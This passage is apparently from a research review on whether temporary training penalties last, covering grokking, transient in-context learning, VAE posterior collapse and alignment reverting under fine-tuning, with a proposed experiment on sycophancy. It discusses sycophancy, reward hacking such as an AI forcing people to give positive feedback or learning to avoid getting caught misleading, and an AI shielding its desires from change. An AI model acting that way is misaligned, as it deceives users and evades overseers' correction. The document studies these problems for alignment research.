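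The size of the dataset determines which circuit is more efficient. A memorising circuit has to store every additional example, whereas a rule for addition already covers it. Below some critical dataset size, memorising is therefore more efficient, and above it generalising is. Varma and colleagues derived four predictions and tested them on one-layer transformers, mainly with addition modulo 113:

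- Memorising should need larger parameters as the dataset grows, and generalising should not. Networks trained on random labels, which they can only memorise, did need larger parameters for the same logits. Generalising networks did not.
- A network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if training continues on too small a subset of the data. This "ungrokking" happened, with a sharp change from high to near-zero test accuracy around the critical size.
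- The strength of weight decay should not affect the final accuracy after ungrokking. The curves for different strengths almost coincided.
- Near the critical size, the two circuits might share control of the output. At least 6 of 200 runs ended with clearly intermediate accuracy. This is weaker support, because the theory also allowed one circuit to win outright.

Ungrokking resembles the situation after a release. The network had fully learned the generalising solution in the first stage, and that solution still fit every example in the second stage, which contained no wrong labels. The network lost the solution anyway, and its earlier training only delayed the outcome that the smaller dataset favoured.

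The same reasoning applies to a model that agrees with users by default and memorises the exceptions. Each new question with a mistaken user gives the model another exception to memorise, but does not complicate a general rule for weighing evidence. Collecting more such questions should therefore favour the intended solution more than adjusting the weight decay would.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete, because grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly. They suggest that gradient descent itself also tends towards efficient circuits.

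### Why early and late training can favour different solutions

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that such a switch must occur under certain conditions. Their networks start with large weights, α times a fixed starting point, and train with a small weight decay λ. The proof follows the network through three phases:

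1. While the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the data. The network therefore behaves like a linear model with fixed features.
2. Weight decay shrinks the weights to about α exp(−λt) times the starting point, but their direction hardly changes.
3. Once this factor is close to 1, tiny changes in direction no longer suffice. The network moves towards a solution that fits the data with small weights.

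Setting α exp(−λt) to 1 gives the time of the switch:

t ≈ (1/λ) log α.

With α = 100 and λ = 0.0001, this is about 46,000 units of time, or 4.6 million steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Making weight decay ten times as strong moves the switch to 460,000 steps. Raising α from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the time before the switch.

The formula is exact only in the limit of very large α, but it gives a reasonable estimate in one of the paper's experiments, where a model had to complete a multiplication table from 5% of its entries. The model fitted those entries in about 10 steps, but its error on the hidden ones fell only after about a million. The formula puts this drop at 230,000 steps.

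Longer training does not always favour the better solution. In a simple classifier, the early phase spreads weight over many inputs and the late phase concentrates it on a few. Lyu and colleagues observed grokking when the true rule used only 3 of 100,000 inputs. When the rule instead depended on a random direction across all the inputs, test accuracy reached 100% early and later fell to nearly 50% (chance level), which they call "misgrokking". Training accuracy was perfect throughout, so it did not reveal the drop.

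Weight decay sets the pace of the switch, but a developer who turned it off beforehand to keep the early solution would probably only delay the switch. Networks learning modular addition eventually generalised even without weight decay, though less abruptly. The proof also depends on unusually large initial weights, and Lyu and colleagues note that other causes can produce different early and late preferences.

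### In-context learning that appears and fades

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Developers usually want it because it works on tasks absent from training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that it can emerge during training and later disappear.

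They trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth to classify. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the model could find a match and copy its label. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise the labels in its weights. To measure in-context learning, they relabelled the characters 0 or 1 at random in each test sequence, which made memorised labels useless.

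In one study, in-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Most runs in the newer study lasted 50 million steps. Deeper models lost the ability about as fast as shallower ones, but wider models and models trained on more classes lost it more slowly.

Regularisation had the strongest effect, but it depended on the amount and the target:

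- L2 regularisation on the whole model stopped the decline for as long as the runs lasted. Memorised labels faded instead.
- When the L2 weight exceeded 0.0001, in-context learning faded again.
- Weight decay on only the image-processing layers, or only the MLP layers (which previous work had linked to stored facts), reduced the decline.
- Weight decay on only the attention layers did not prevent it.

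Singh and colleagues conclude that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorising does, and that the two compete for space inside the model. Penalising the wrong component can do harm. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified model from other researchers in which regularising the copying mechanism makes in-context learning give way to memorising.

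The regularisers in the 2023 experiments stayed on throughout training, so nothing is known about what happens when they are removed. If L2 regularisation works by penalising in-context learning less than the competing solution, removing it would presumably let in-context learning start declining again.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied this competition in more detail in a follow-up with a two-layer transformer, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They found that a hybrid strategy replaced in-context learning. The hybrid outputs the label it has memorised for a character, but only if that label also appears in the context. Both strategies use the same second layer. The switch happens in the first layer, where the attention heads go from attending to the previous item to attending to the current one.

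The shared layer helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network made little progress. It learned quickly once the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that was using the hybrid when its training ended.

They also varied the order of the data, starting with sequences that only the hybrid could solve and then switching to the ordinary ones. In-context learning appeared and later faded if the switch came early, but never appeared if it came late. In every case, the model ended up using the hybrid.

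A simple loss function reproduces this pattern:

(E₁ + μ) E₂ + k × overlap.

E₁ is the error of in-context learning, E₂ is the error of the hybrid, and the overlap term penalises the network for using both. The network picks up in-context learning faster than the hybrid. But if μ is positive, perfect in-context learning still leaves a loss of μE₂, so training continues to improve the hybrid until it takes over. If μ is zero, in-context learning alone brings the loss to zero and remains.

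This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. In the original data, the matching character was a different drawing from the one to classify, which made matching less precise. When the researchers used the identical drawing in both places, in-context learning persisted in the small model and showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer one.

The most useful result of the series for a staged schedule may be that the solution that arrived first lasted if it had no disadvantage in loss, but even a small persistent disadvantage eventually removed it. The successful change altered the data for the whole run.

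### A general solution that gives way to memorising

Carroll and colleagues studied a similar decline in a problem where the competing solutions have exact formulas. Each training sequence has a hidden task **t**, which is a list of eight numbers. The sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y), where y is the product **t**·x plus noise, and a transformer predicts each y from the pairs before it. The tasks come from a fixed set of M tasks.

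The general solution is ridge regression, which estimates the task as

**t̂** = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY,

where X and Y hold the pairs seen so far, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. It works for any task. The memorising solution instead averages the M training tasks, with the most weight on those that best fit the pairs so far. It has a lower loss on the training tasks but does badly on new ones.

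| Number of training tasks | Course of training |
|---|---|
| fewer than 6 | directly to memorising |
| 16 to 128 | close to ridge regression, then memorising |
| 182 and 256 | ends between the two |
| 362 or more | ridge regression, with no later switch |

The main experiments varied the number of tasks and did not compare regularisers. With more tasks, the model kept the general solution for longer, and with enough tasks it did so until the end of training. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to a changing balance between loss and complexity, because memorising more tasks requires a more complex solution and gives a smaller advantage in loss. Their complexity measurements mostly support this explanation. The estimate for memorising rose with the number of tasks and overtook the estimate for ridge regression at about the point where the temporary phase began, but it unexpectedly stopped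 rising above 32 tasks.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers a rival explanation that involves no competition between circuits. It analyses kernel regression, which has fixed features and so cannot develop new internal mechanisms. As the number of examples grows, kernel regression learns the memorising solution piece by piece, starting with the simplest terms. It first learns the average training task. After it has learned the terms of degree three, its predictions are close to those of ridge regression. Higher-degree terms then pull each prediction towards the nearest training task.

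On this view, the general solution is an unfinished version of the memorising one. The theory matched experiments with up to 50,000 examples. Turnbull and Simon also report that removing the higher-order statistics of the training tasks, such as skewness, without changing the number of tasks made transformers memorise much later.

The two explanations have different consequences for a release. If the general solution has its own basin, a schedule might hold the network there. If the solution is only a stage on the way to memorising, the network has no minimum to settle in, as in the double well when the tilt is too steep. A developer could then only slow the move to memorising, stop training early or change the data.

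### Loss against complexity

The earlier comparison of a simple solution with a complex one used a formula for Bayesian inference from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. In this theory, the negative logarithm of the total probability weight around a solution is its free energy F, and the solution with the lower free energy is more probable. For n samples,

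F ≈ nL + c log n,

where L is again the solution's average loss and c its complexity.

The formula comes from the integral of exp(−nℓ(θ)) over the parameters θ near the solution, weighted by their initial probability. Here ℓ(θ) is the loss:

1. At the minimum the loss is L, so the integrand is exp(−nL).
2. Parameters whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing.
3. The volume of the remaining region shrinks in proportion to n^(−c) as n grows.

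The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nL) × n^(−c), and its negative logarithm is nL + c log n. If the loss rises quadratically in each of d directions, the region's width in each is proportional to n^(−1/2), so c = d/2. Directions in which the loss is flat add nothing to c. The complexity c thus measures how precisely the data must determine the parameters.

Suppose the intended solution has a loss 0.001 lower than the sycophantic one but a complexity 10 higher. The two free energies are equal when

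0.001 n = 10 log n,

which happens at about n = 117,000. The change is sharp: with 5% more samples, the odds in favour of the intended solution already exceed 100 to 1.

If raters reward the truth, a gap of 0.001 nats corresponds to users who are wrong about once in 10,000 questions, and the model would have seen about 12 mistaken users by the crossover. In the earlier example, where users are wrong 5% of the time, the crossover at 280 samples comes after 14 mistaken users. So the number of questions that distinguish the two solutions matters much more than the total amount of data.

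If raters reward agreement, the loss gap reverses sign. The table shows the free energy of the sycophantic solution minus that of the intended one, for a loss gap of 0.001 in each direction. A positive number favours the intended solution.

| Samples | Raters reward the truth | Raters reward agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −82 | −102 |
| 117,000 | about 0 | −234 |
| 1,000,000 | +862 | −1,138 |

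More data eventually favours the intended solution if raters reward the truth, but only strengthens sycophancy if they reward agreement.

We can include a temporary penalty in the same calculation by counting it as part of the evidence. If a penalty adds 0.02 to the sycophantic solution's loss on each of the first 10,000 samples, it permanently raises that solution's free energy by 200.

If raters reward the truth, the intended solution takes the lead at about 3,900 samples with the penalty, instead of 117,000 without it, and never loses it. The penalty outweighs the advantage that simplicity would have given sycophancy, and by the time the penalty no longer matters, the data favour the intended solution. If raters reward agreement, the intended solution leads from about 4,400 samples to 86,000, and then sycophancy takes over, so the penalty only delays it.

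### From Bayesian inference to gradient descent

It is still a conjecture that this Bayesian formula applies to gradient descent. In Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' version, gradient descent at a given step prefers the solution that Bayesian inference would prefer for some number of samples, and that number grows during training. Their main example is the temporary ridge solution.

Other results fit the formula less well. It implies that memorising should always win in the end if it has the lower loss, but Carroll and colleagues found that models with 362 or more tasks never switched from ridge regression to memorising. They suggest several possible reasons, including limited capacity, too little training and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference, but don't settle on one.

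Grokking is also a problem for the formula, because the network memorises the training data before it learns the general solution. Both solutions fit the data, so the formula's two main terms favour the general one from the start because it is simpler. Smaller terms in the full formula may explain why memorisation comes first, but Varma and colleagues' explanation relies on learning speed, which the formula leaves out.

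It also leaves out barriers like the one in the double well, because Bayesian inference compares all regions of parameter space at once, whereas gradient descent has to move between them. Finally, it is unclear what n means when a model sees the same data repeatedly, since ten passes over 1,000 questions could count as 1,000 samples or 10,000. The formula is therefore better at predicting the direction of a switch than its timing.

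### The norm-hierarchy claim

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, claim that they can predict the date. They propose that grokking and the abandonment of shortcuts are the same process, in which weight decay slowly moves a network from a shortcut with large weights to a better solution with smaller ones. Their law for the delay is

T ∝ (1/γ) log(V_shortcut / V_intended),

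where V is the squared size of the weights for each solution and γ is the rate at which they shrink. For ordinary gradient descent, γ is the learning rate times the weight decay. The logarithm appears for the same reason as in Lyu and colleagues' proof: weight decay shrinks the weights by a constant fraction at each step.

The law requires the shortcut to have the larger weights, but the paper contradicts itself about whether it does. In one remark, the paper argues that shortcuts need large weights because they rely on a few strong cues. Shortly afterwards, it says that networks find shortcuts first because shortcuts have smaller weights, and it assumes the same when discussing language models. If the shortcut has the smaller weights, the logarithm is negative and weight decay pushes the network towards the shortcut, as L2 regularisation did in Puli and colleagues' example.

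The main experiment added coloured borders to CIFAR-10 images. The border colour matched the class in 95% of training images, and Truong and Truong tested the networks on images without borders. Under the law, the delay should have been proportional to 1/λ, but the correlation was −0.43. Truong and Truong attribute the failure to a lack of "clean norm separation", meaning that the size of the weights did not clearly distinguish the two solutions. That may be true, but a developer would then have to check for this separation before relying on the law.

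Accuracy did not follow the predicted pattern in the main network either. Moderate weight decay should have worked best:

| Weight decay | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| weak (0.001–0.01) | 58–69% |
| moderate (0.05–0.3) | 55–58% |
| strong (0.5–1.0) | 26–44% |

A larger network, ResNet-18, performed best with moderate weight decay, but the size of its weights was a poor guide to which cue it used. In two versions with different normalisation layers, the squared size of the weights fell by about two thirds from its peak, yet one version reached 78.1% accuracy without borders and the other only 50.5%. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, worst-group accuracy was highest with the weakest weight decay. On Waterbirds, it stayed below 10% whatever the weight decay.

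Changing how often the border matched the class gave the clearest result. Accuracy without borders was 78.2% at a match rate of 50%, 58.5% at 95%, and 10.2% (chance level) at 100%. The training loss can explain this without reference to the size of the weights. When the border always matches, using the rest of the image brings no advantage, and further training on the same data will not create one.

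## Telling a lasting effect from a delay

A network can hold a solution for thousands of steps and still lose it, so a good result soon after release is weak evidence of a lasting effect. Researchers have followed two kinds of model past that point. They have studied variational autoencoders, where a staged schedule against an unwanted solution has been standard since 2015, and language models that developers train to behave safely and then train further on something else.

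### KL annealing and posterior collapse

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder turns an input x, such as a sentence, into a probability distribution q(z|x) over a short list of numbers z, called the latent variable. The decoder receives a sample of z and tries to reproduce x. Training minimises

−E[log p(x|z)] + β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where β is normally 1. The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, p(z) is a fixed distribution called the prior, usually a standard normal, and the KL divergence charges the encoder for making z depend on x. At β = 1 the sum is an upper bound on −log p(x), the loss that developers would minimise if they could compute it.

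Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, wanted the latent variable z to capture global features of a sentence, such as its topic and style. Their decoder predicted each word from z and the words before it. Almost every ordinary run ended in posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs the prior for every sentence, the KL term falls to zero and the decoder ignores z.

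Fu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Annealing Schedule*, explain how the latent variable z can stay uninformative. The decoder can get information from z or from the previous words. Early in training, z is close to noise but the previous words are already useful, so the decoder learns to rely on the words. Almost no gradient then reaches the encoder to make z informative.

Bowman and colleagues' remedy, KL annealing, starts the KL term's weight, β, at 0 and gradually raises it to 1. During the schedule, the loss equals the full loss minus (1 − β) times the KL term. Annealing is therefore a temporary regulariser that rewards the use of z. Its weight, 1 − β, falls from 1 to 0, and the regulariser is fully released when β reaches 1.

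On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the KL term rose steeply while β was low, dropped as β increased, then slowly recovered. It ended at about 2 nats per sentence, out of a total loss of 101. This looks like a small lasting effect, though not of annealing alone, because the model also used word dropout, which hides some of the previous words from the decoder. When all the previous words were hidden, the KL term rose to 15 nats. Bowman and colleagues also searched only among settings that gave a non-trivial KL term, and reported each model at its best step on validation data.

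According to *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022), annealing normally needs word dropout or early stopping, because without either, the KL term still falls to zero once β reaches 1.

### Repeating the schedule

Fu and colleagues proposed raising β several times. By default they divide training into four cycles, and within each cycle

β = min(1, 2τ),

where τ runs from 0 to 1. Half of each cycle raises β and the other half trains on the full objective. Each new cycle lets the decoder learn from a better z than the last one did. On the Penn Treebank, the final KL term was 1.96 nats with this schedule and 0.91 with a single rise, at almost the same total loss.

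The two schedules did not have equal time to collapse, however. Of the 40 training epochs, the single rise took 10 and left 30 on the full objective, while the last cycle of the default schedule spent only 5 there. Some of the default schedule's advantage could therefore come from delaying collapse. But results improved from one cycle to the next, and each cycle ended after the same time at full weight, so repetition did help. Fu and colleagues also tried a permanent change to the objective by stopping the single rise at β = 0.5. This gave a KL term of 9.6 nats but a worse total loss, 107.0 instead of 102.6.

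*A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text* (Li, He and colleagues, 2019) compared more methods on the same text. One, from *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019), updates the encoder several times for each decoder update early in training, then returns to ordinary training. Another, encoder pretraining, first trains the encoder without the KL term. Free bits, from *Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (2016), removes any benefit from pushing the KL term below a chosen minimum and stays on throughout training. In the table, an active unit is one of the 32 numbers in z whose value depends on the input.

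| Method | Constraint at the end | KL (nats) | Active units | Full loss on test text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 0.00 | 0 | 101.27 |
| Annealing | released | 0.00 | 0 | 101.28 |
| Cyclical annealing | released | 1.37 | 5 | 103.22 |
| Extra encoder updates | released | 0.93 | 4 | 101.19 |
| Encoder pretraining | released | 0.00 | 0 | 101.46 |
| Encoder pretraining and annealing | released | 1.01 | 2 | 100.68 |
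| Free bits, target 3 nats | kept | 2.96 | 32 | 102.90 |
| Encoder pretraining and free bits, target 4 nats | kept | 4.99 | 32 | 101.90 |

The losses in the last column help explain the other results. Two released methods still made some use of z and had a lower loss than the collapsed model, so the objective did not favour full collapse. Both versions with free bits had a higher loss than the collapsed model, and they kept all 32 units only under a permanent constraint. Cyclical annealing kept five units, also at a higher loss. This is consistent with an unfinished collapse, but nobody extended the run to check. On a second dataset of longer Yahoo texts, extra encoder updates kept 15 active units, again at a lower loss than collapse (328.4 against 329.1).

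Encoder pretraining alone is the clearest case of an effect that did not last. Training began with an encoder that carried useful information, but the model collapsed "immediately" under the full objective. Pretraining with free bits gave a higher loss than the collapsed model but a better perplexity, 96.2 compared with 101.4. The loss was a poor guide to which language model was better because it is only a bound on the quantity of interest.

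### When the objective itself favours collapse

In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) worked out when collapse is a maximum of the training objective and when training only pauses there. They used a linear VAE, whose decoder outputs a multiple of z plus noise with variance σ².

Suppose the data vary in one direction with variance v, and the decoder's output is wz plus noise. The best weight satisfies

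w² = v − βσ²,

or w = 0 if the right side is negative. With v = 2 and σ² = 3, the decoder uses z at first (w² = 2 at β = 0), but w reaches zero at β = 2/3. If β rises linearly over 100 epochs, collapse arrives at epoch 67, and no slower schedule can prevent it. With σ² = 1, w² ends at 1. Ordinary training would also get there, because w = 0 is then unstable. In this simple model the schedule changes how long z stays in use, and the final objective decides whether it does.

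The effect in deep networks was similar. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on handwritten digits for 1,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. They counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL term was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of inputs. With σ² fixed at 10, 90% of dimensions collapsed, compared with 27% at 1 and 3% at 0.1.

They then raised β from 0 to 1 over the first 100 epochs, with σ² still fixed. At epoch 80 fewer dimensions had collapsed, but by the end of training the collapsed solution had returned. They call this "temporary relief". It is a clean example of delay because training continued for 900 epochs after β reached 1, without a drop in the learning rate that could have masked the change. The epoch 80 measurement came before β reached 1, though, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly the effect disappeared afterwards.

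Annealing worked better when the model could also learn σ². While β was small, the model learned to reconstruct its inputs more precisely and reduced σ² further than in ordinary training, and fewer dimensions were collapsed at the end. The effect of the early stage outlasted the schedule because it had changed σ², which affects which solutions are stable. The starting value of σ² mattered in a similar way without annealing. Models that started at 10 and 0.01 ended close together, at 1.32 and 1.19, but 74% of dimensions collapsed in the first and 23% in the second.

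Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the rule to non-linear networks in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*. They found that collapse becomes stable when σ² exceeds the data's largest variance in any direction. In a test with artificial data whose largest variance was 1, the KL term reached zero at σ² = 1, as predicted. A developer could compute such a threshold before training to learn whether a temporary schedule has any chance of working, but no comparable threshold exists for sycophancy.

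*Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs* (2019) goes further than free bits and makes a zero KL term impossible. One simple way is to fix different variances for q and the prior, such as 0.1 and 1, which keeps the KL term at 0.70 nats or more. But q could still be the same for every input, so a positive KL term is necessary but not sufficient for a useful z. In Li, He and colleagues' experiments, one version of free bits likewise had a KL term of 7.05 nats with only four active units.

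Gradually removing such a floor has been proposed but not tested. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes a network in which parts of z never recovered once their KL term fell to zero, even with a floor on that term. The paper suggests a floor that starts high and decays to zero, so that the network learns to use the information in z before the constraint ends.

### Aligned language models under further training

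The best-known evidence on reversion in language models comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which argues that models are elastic, meaning that after fine-tuning for safety or another desired behaviour, they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

Their theoretical argument treats a language model as a way of compressing its data. If the pretraining data are k times as large as the alignment data, adding a little unrelated data worsens the model's fit to the alignment data by an amount proportional to k times the loss of fit to the pretraining data. Pretraining sets are vastly larger than alignment sets, so alignment should degrade first. The theorem assumes that all the datasets have a particular statistical form and that the model fits them jointly. Real fine-tuning trains only on the newest data, starting from wherever earlier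 training ended, so the theorem describes how the joint optimum tends to shift rather than how a model changes during training after a release.

Ji and colleagues tested whether it is easier to train a model back to an earlier state than forward to a later one. They fine-tuned a model for one epoch and saved it after each third of the data. They then trained the earlier checkpoints on the later ones' answers (forward) and the later checkpoints on the earlier ones' answers (backward). The training loss was lower backward in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. For Llama 2 7B on a set of general instructions, it was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward. In some comparisons the gap was tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different target texts, and answers from earlier checkpoints may simply be easier to predict.

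A second experiment trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. A parallel version used positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more of the safe answers started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. It was steeper in larger models (the sizes compared were 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining.

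Ji and colleagues also reversed the training order for film reviews, putting negative examples first. The rebound appeared again, so it isn't specific to bad behaviour. It is fast at first partly because a model that gives safe answers 99% of the time makes a larger error on each unsafe example than one that gives them 80% of the time. But this doesn't explain why the more thoroughly trained models ended lower.

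The experiment's limitation for a staged schedule is that its second stage taught the opposite behaviour, as raters who reward agreement would. Any theory predicts some reversal in that case. The experiment shows how little data the reversal takes, but it doesn't test what happens when later training is neutral.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to neutral training. It compares models that received alignment data from the first token of pretraining with models that received it later. After the usual post-training, all of them trained on 60,000 educational chemistry samples. Every model then scored worse on tests of its values, but those aligned from the start still scored best. An early start gave no clear protection against jailbreaks, however, and the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%.

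The same intervention therefore had a lasting effect on one measure but not on another. Mixing 3,000 earlier safety samples into the chemistry data, just under 5% of the total, brought the success rate back to about 2% for every model. Like free bits, this mixing is a small constraint that stays in place throughout training.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) finds that adding synthetic documents to the pretraining data improves alignment in ways that complement later post-training, with little loss of general ability. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a formula for how a measure of alignment changes with each update. The formula predicts that later fine-tuning can reverse alignment, but that the earlier alignment leaves a hidden trace, so the model regains the behaviour faster when trained on the alignment data again. Experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and sentiment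 confirmed both predictions. A model that seems to have lost the effects of early training can therefore still differ from one that never had it.

### Stopping before the unwanted solution appears

If the unwanted solution appears late, a developer could stop training before it appears. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examines this idea in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He considers a future brain-like AI in which one algorithm learns how the world works and another adjusts the system's desires to match a reward.

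The reward will contain errors, and the longer the second algorithm runs, the more closely the AI's desires fit them. The result is reward hacking, which Byrnes also calls specification gaming, such as an AI forcing people to give it positive feedback. Switching off the second algorithm at some point, while the AI continues to learn about the world, should limit this.

Byrnes thinks plain early stopping is too crude, because it relies on the intended desire being simpler than the unwanted one and coming first. His counterexample is honesty. "Don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person believes, so neither is obviously simpler. Because getting caught immediately and visibly annoys the other person, he expects the AI to learn the second desire first, in which case training goes wrong from the first update.

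Stopping training early would not prevent sycophancy in a model that learns to agree with users before it learns to weigh evidence. Early stopping suits cases where the desired ability appears first and then fades, as in-context learning did in small transformers. A temporary penalty could create that order, and the developer could then stop training while the intended solution was in place. But the penalty may only have delayed the shortcut, which could still emerge if someone fine-tuned the model again.

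Byrnes thinks more selective ways to stop might work better. A developer could insert a desire directly and prevent other desires from outgrowing it, or allow updates only in certain situations. He suggests that human compassion works in the second way, because people learn it from others who are present and don't unlearn it when those others are absent. An AI might also protect its own desires from change, which is helpful if they are good and dangerous if they are not.

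Two problems remain even if the stop is well timed:

- Which desires the AI ends up with depends on the order in which it acquired them, and perhaps on the random seed. Byrnes considers this a minor problem.
- The AI has to apply a fixed desire, such as one for "human flourishing", to situations unlike any in training. The concept itself shifts as the AI learns more, and nothing corrects it any longer. He considers this the major problem.

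Replying to the essay, one reader disputes the second point, arguing that current language models already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral cases using what they absorbed from text. Byrnes also treats KL penalties in RLHF as a separate matter, because they restrict behaviour and his argument is about desires. His argument therefore applies to present language models only by analogy. Still, a test of persistence would miss the problem he describes, because a solution can last exactly as intended and be wrong for new situations.

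### A test for delay

A direct test can use the question-answering example. Suppose a pilot run without a penalty becomes sycophantic after about 10,000 steps. The main experiment could then give four groups of models the same 140,000 steps each:

| Group | Steps 0–20,000 | Steps 20,000–40,000 | Steps 40,000–140,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early penalty | penalty | none | none |
| Late penalty | none | penalty | none |
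| Constant penalty | penalty | penalty | penalty |
| No penalty | none | none | none |

The late group goes through the stages in reverse order and then has its penalty released. Without that release, it would finish training with the penalty still in force and look better for that reason alone. The early and late groups need to be compared twice, once at the same total number of steps and once at the same number of steps since release.

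The test should use questions that the model answers correctly when the user gives no view, but on which the user is mistaken. The main score is how often the model adopts the user's answer once the user gives a view. Researchers should also record how far that view shifts the log-odds of the right answer, since a confident model can be swayed without changing its answer. Some questions should come from subjects absent from training, and some should only hint at the user's view, in case the model has replaced one cue with another. Training loss is not a substitute for these measurements. In the VAEs, even the KL term, which seemed to measure use of z directly, could be high when the model made little use of z.

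The whole experiment should run once with labels from raters who reward the truth and once with labels from raters who reward agreement. If the intended solution persists in the first case, that is weaker evidence of a lasting effect, because the loss favours that solution anyway.

**The learning rate** should stay constant after release, as in Lucas and colleagues' experiment, so that small steps cannot make a delay look like a lasting effect.

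The early group trains for 120,000 steps after release, twelve times as long as the pilot run took to become sycophantic, because a shorter test could miss a slow return. Suppose sycophancy is 5% at release and 60% without a penalty, and has risen to 7% after 10,000 steps. If the gap keeps shrinking by the same proportion every 10,000 steps, half of the benefit will be gone after about 187,000 steps. In the BERT experiment, an advantage visible at 100,000 steps had faded by 300,000. Where researchers can estimate the loss and complexity of both solutions, they can use the crossover formula to estimate roughly how long to wait.

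Each group needs several random seeds. If the sycophancy rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, five seeds per group can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. Averages can also hide a sudden switch in one run, so the results of each run should be reported separately.

Even if none of the five early-penalty runs returns to sycophancy in 120,000 steps, the penalty may only have delayed it. If such switches occur at random with a constant rate, the average wait is at least 200,000 steps, with 95% confidence. The calculation cannot rule out a switch that always comes at a particular later time, as in grokking.

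At the end, copies of every model should be fine-tuned on sets of 100 to 2,000 examples that reward agreement, as in Ji and colleagues' reversal, to measure how many examples it takes to restore half of the lost sycophancy. Other copies should be fine-tuned on neutral material such as the chemistry samples. Any model that becomes sycophantic again should then be trained on some honest examples, to see whether it recovers faster than a model from the group without a penalty.

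### What each result would imply

| Result | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| Early group stays honest although raters reward agreement, in every seed | Evidence of a barrier that training does not cross within the tested time |
| Early group stays honest when raters reward the truth, and the group without a penalty stays sycophantic | The penalty helped training find a solution that the loss already favoured |
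| Both of these groups become honest | The penalty at most saved time |
| Early group drifts back in every seed | A delay, whose length the curve measures |
| Early group switches back suddenly, in some seeds only | A barrier that noise can cross; the share of runs that switch matters more than the average |
| Late group does as well as early group | The penalty matters but its timing does not |
| Late group returns to sycophancy and early group does not | The order matters, as a critical period would predict |
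| Constant group also becomes sycophantic | The penalty is too weak or the model has found a substitute cue, so the release tests nothing |
| Early group stays honest but gives way to biased data as quickly as the group without a penalty | The solution lasts only while later data do not oppose it |
| Early group becomes sycophantic but relearns honesty faster | The behaviour was temporary, but a trace of the early training remains |

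Several of these results can occur together. A model might stay honest throughout ordinary training, become dishonest after 200 biased examples, and then recover after 50 honest ones. That could be good enough for a company that controls all later training, but it would offer little protection to a developer who publishes the model's weights, because anyone could train the model on 200 biased examples.
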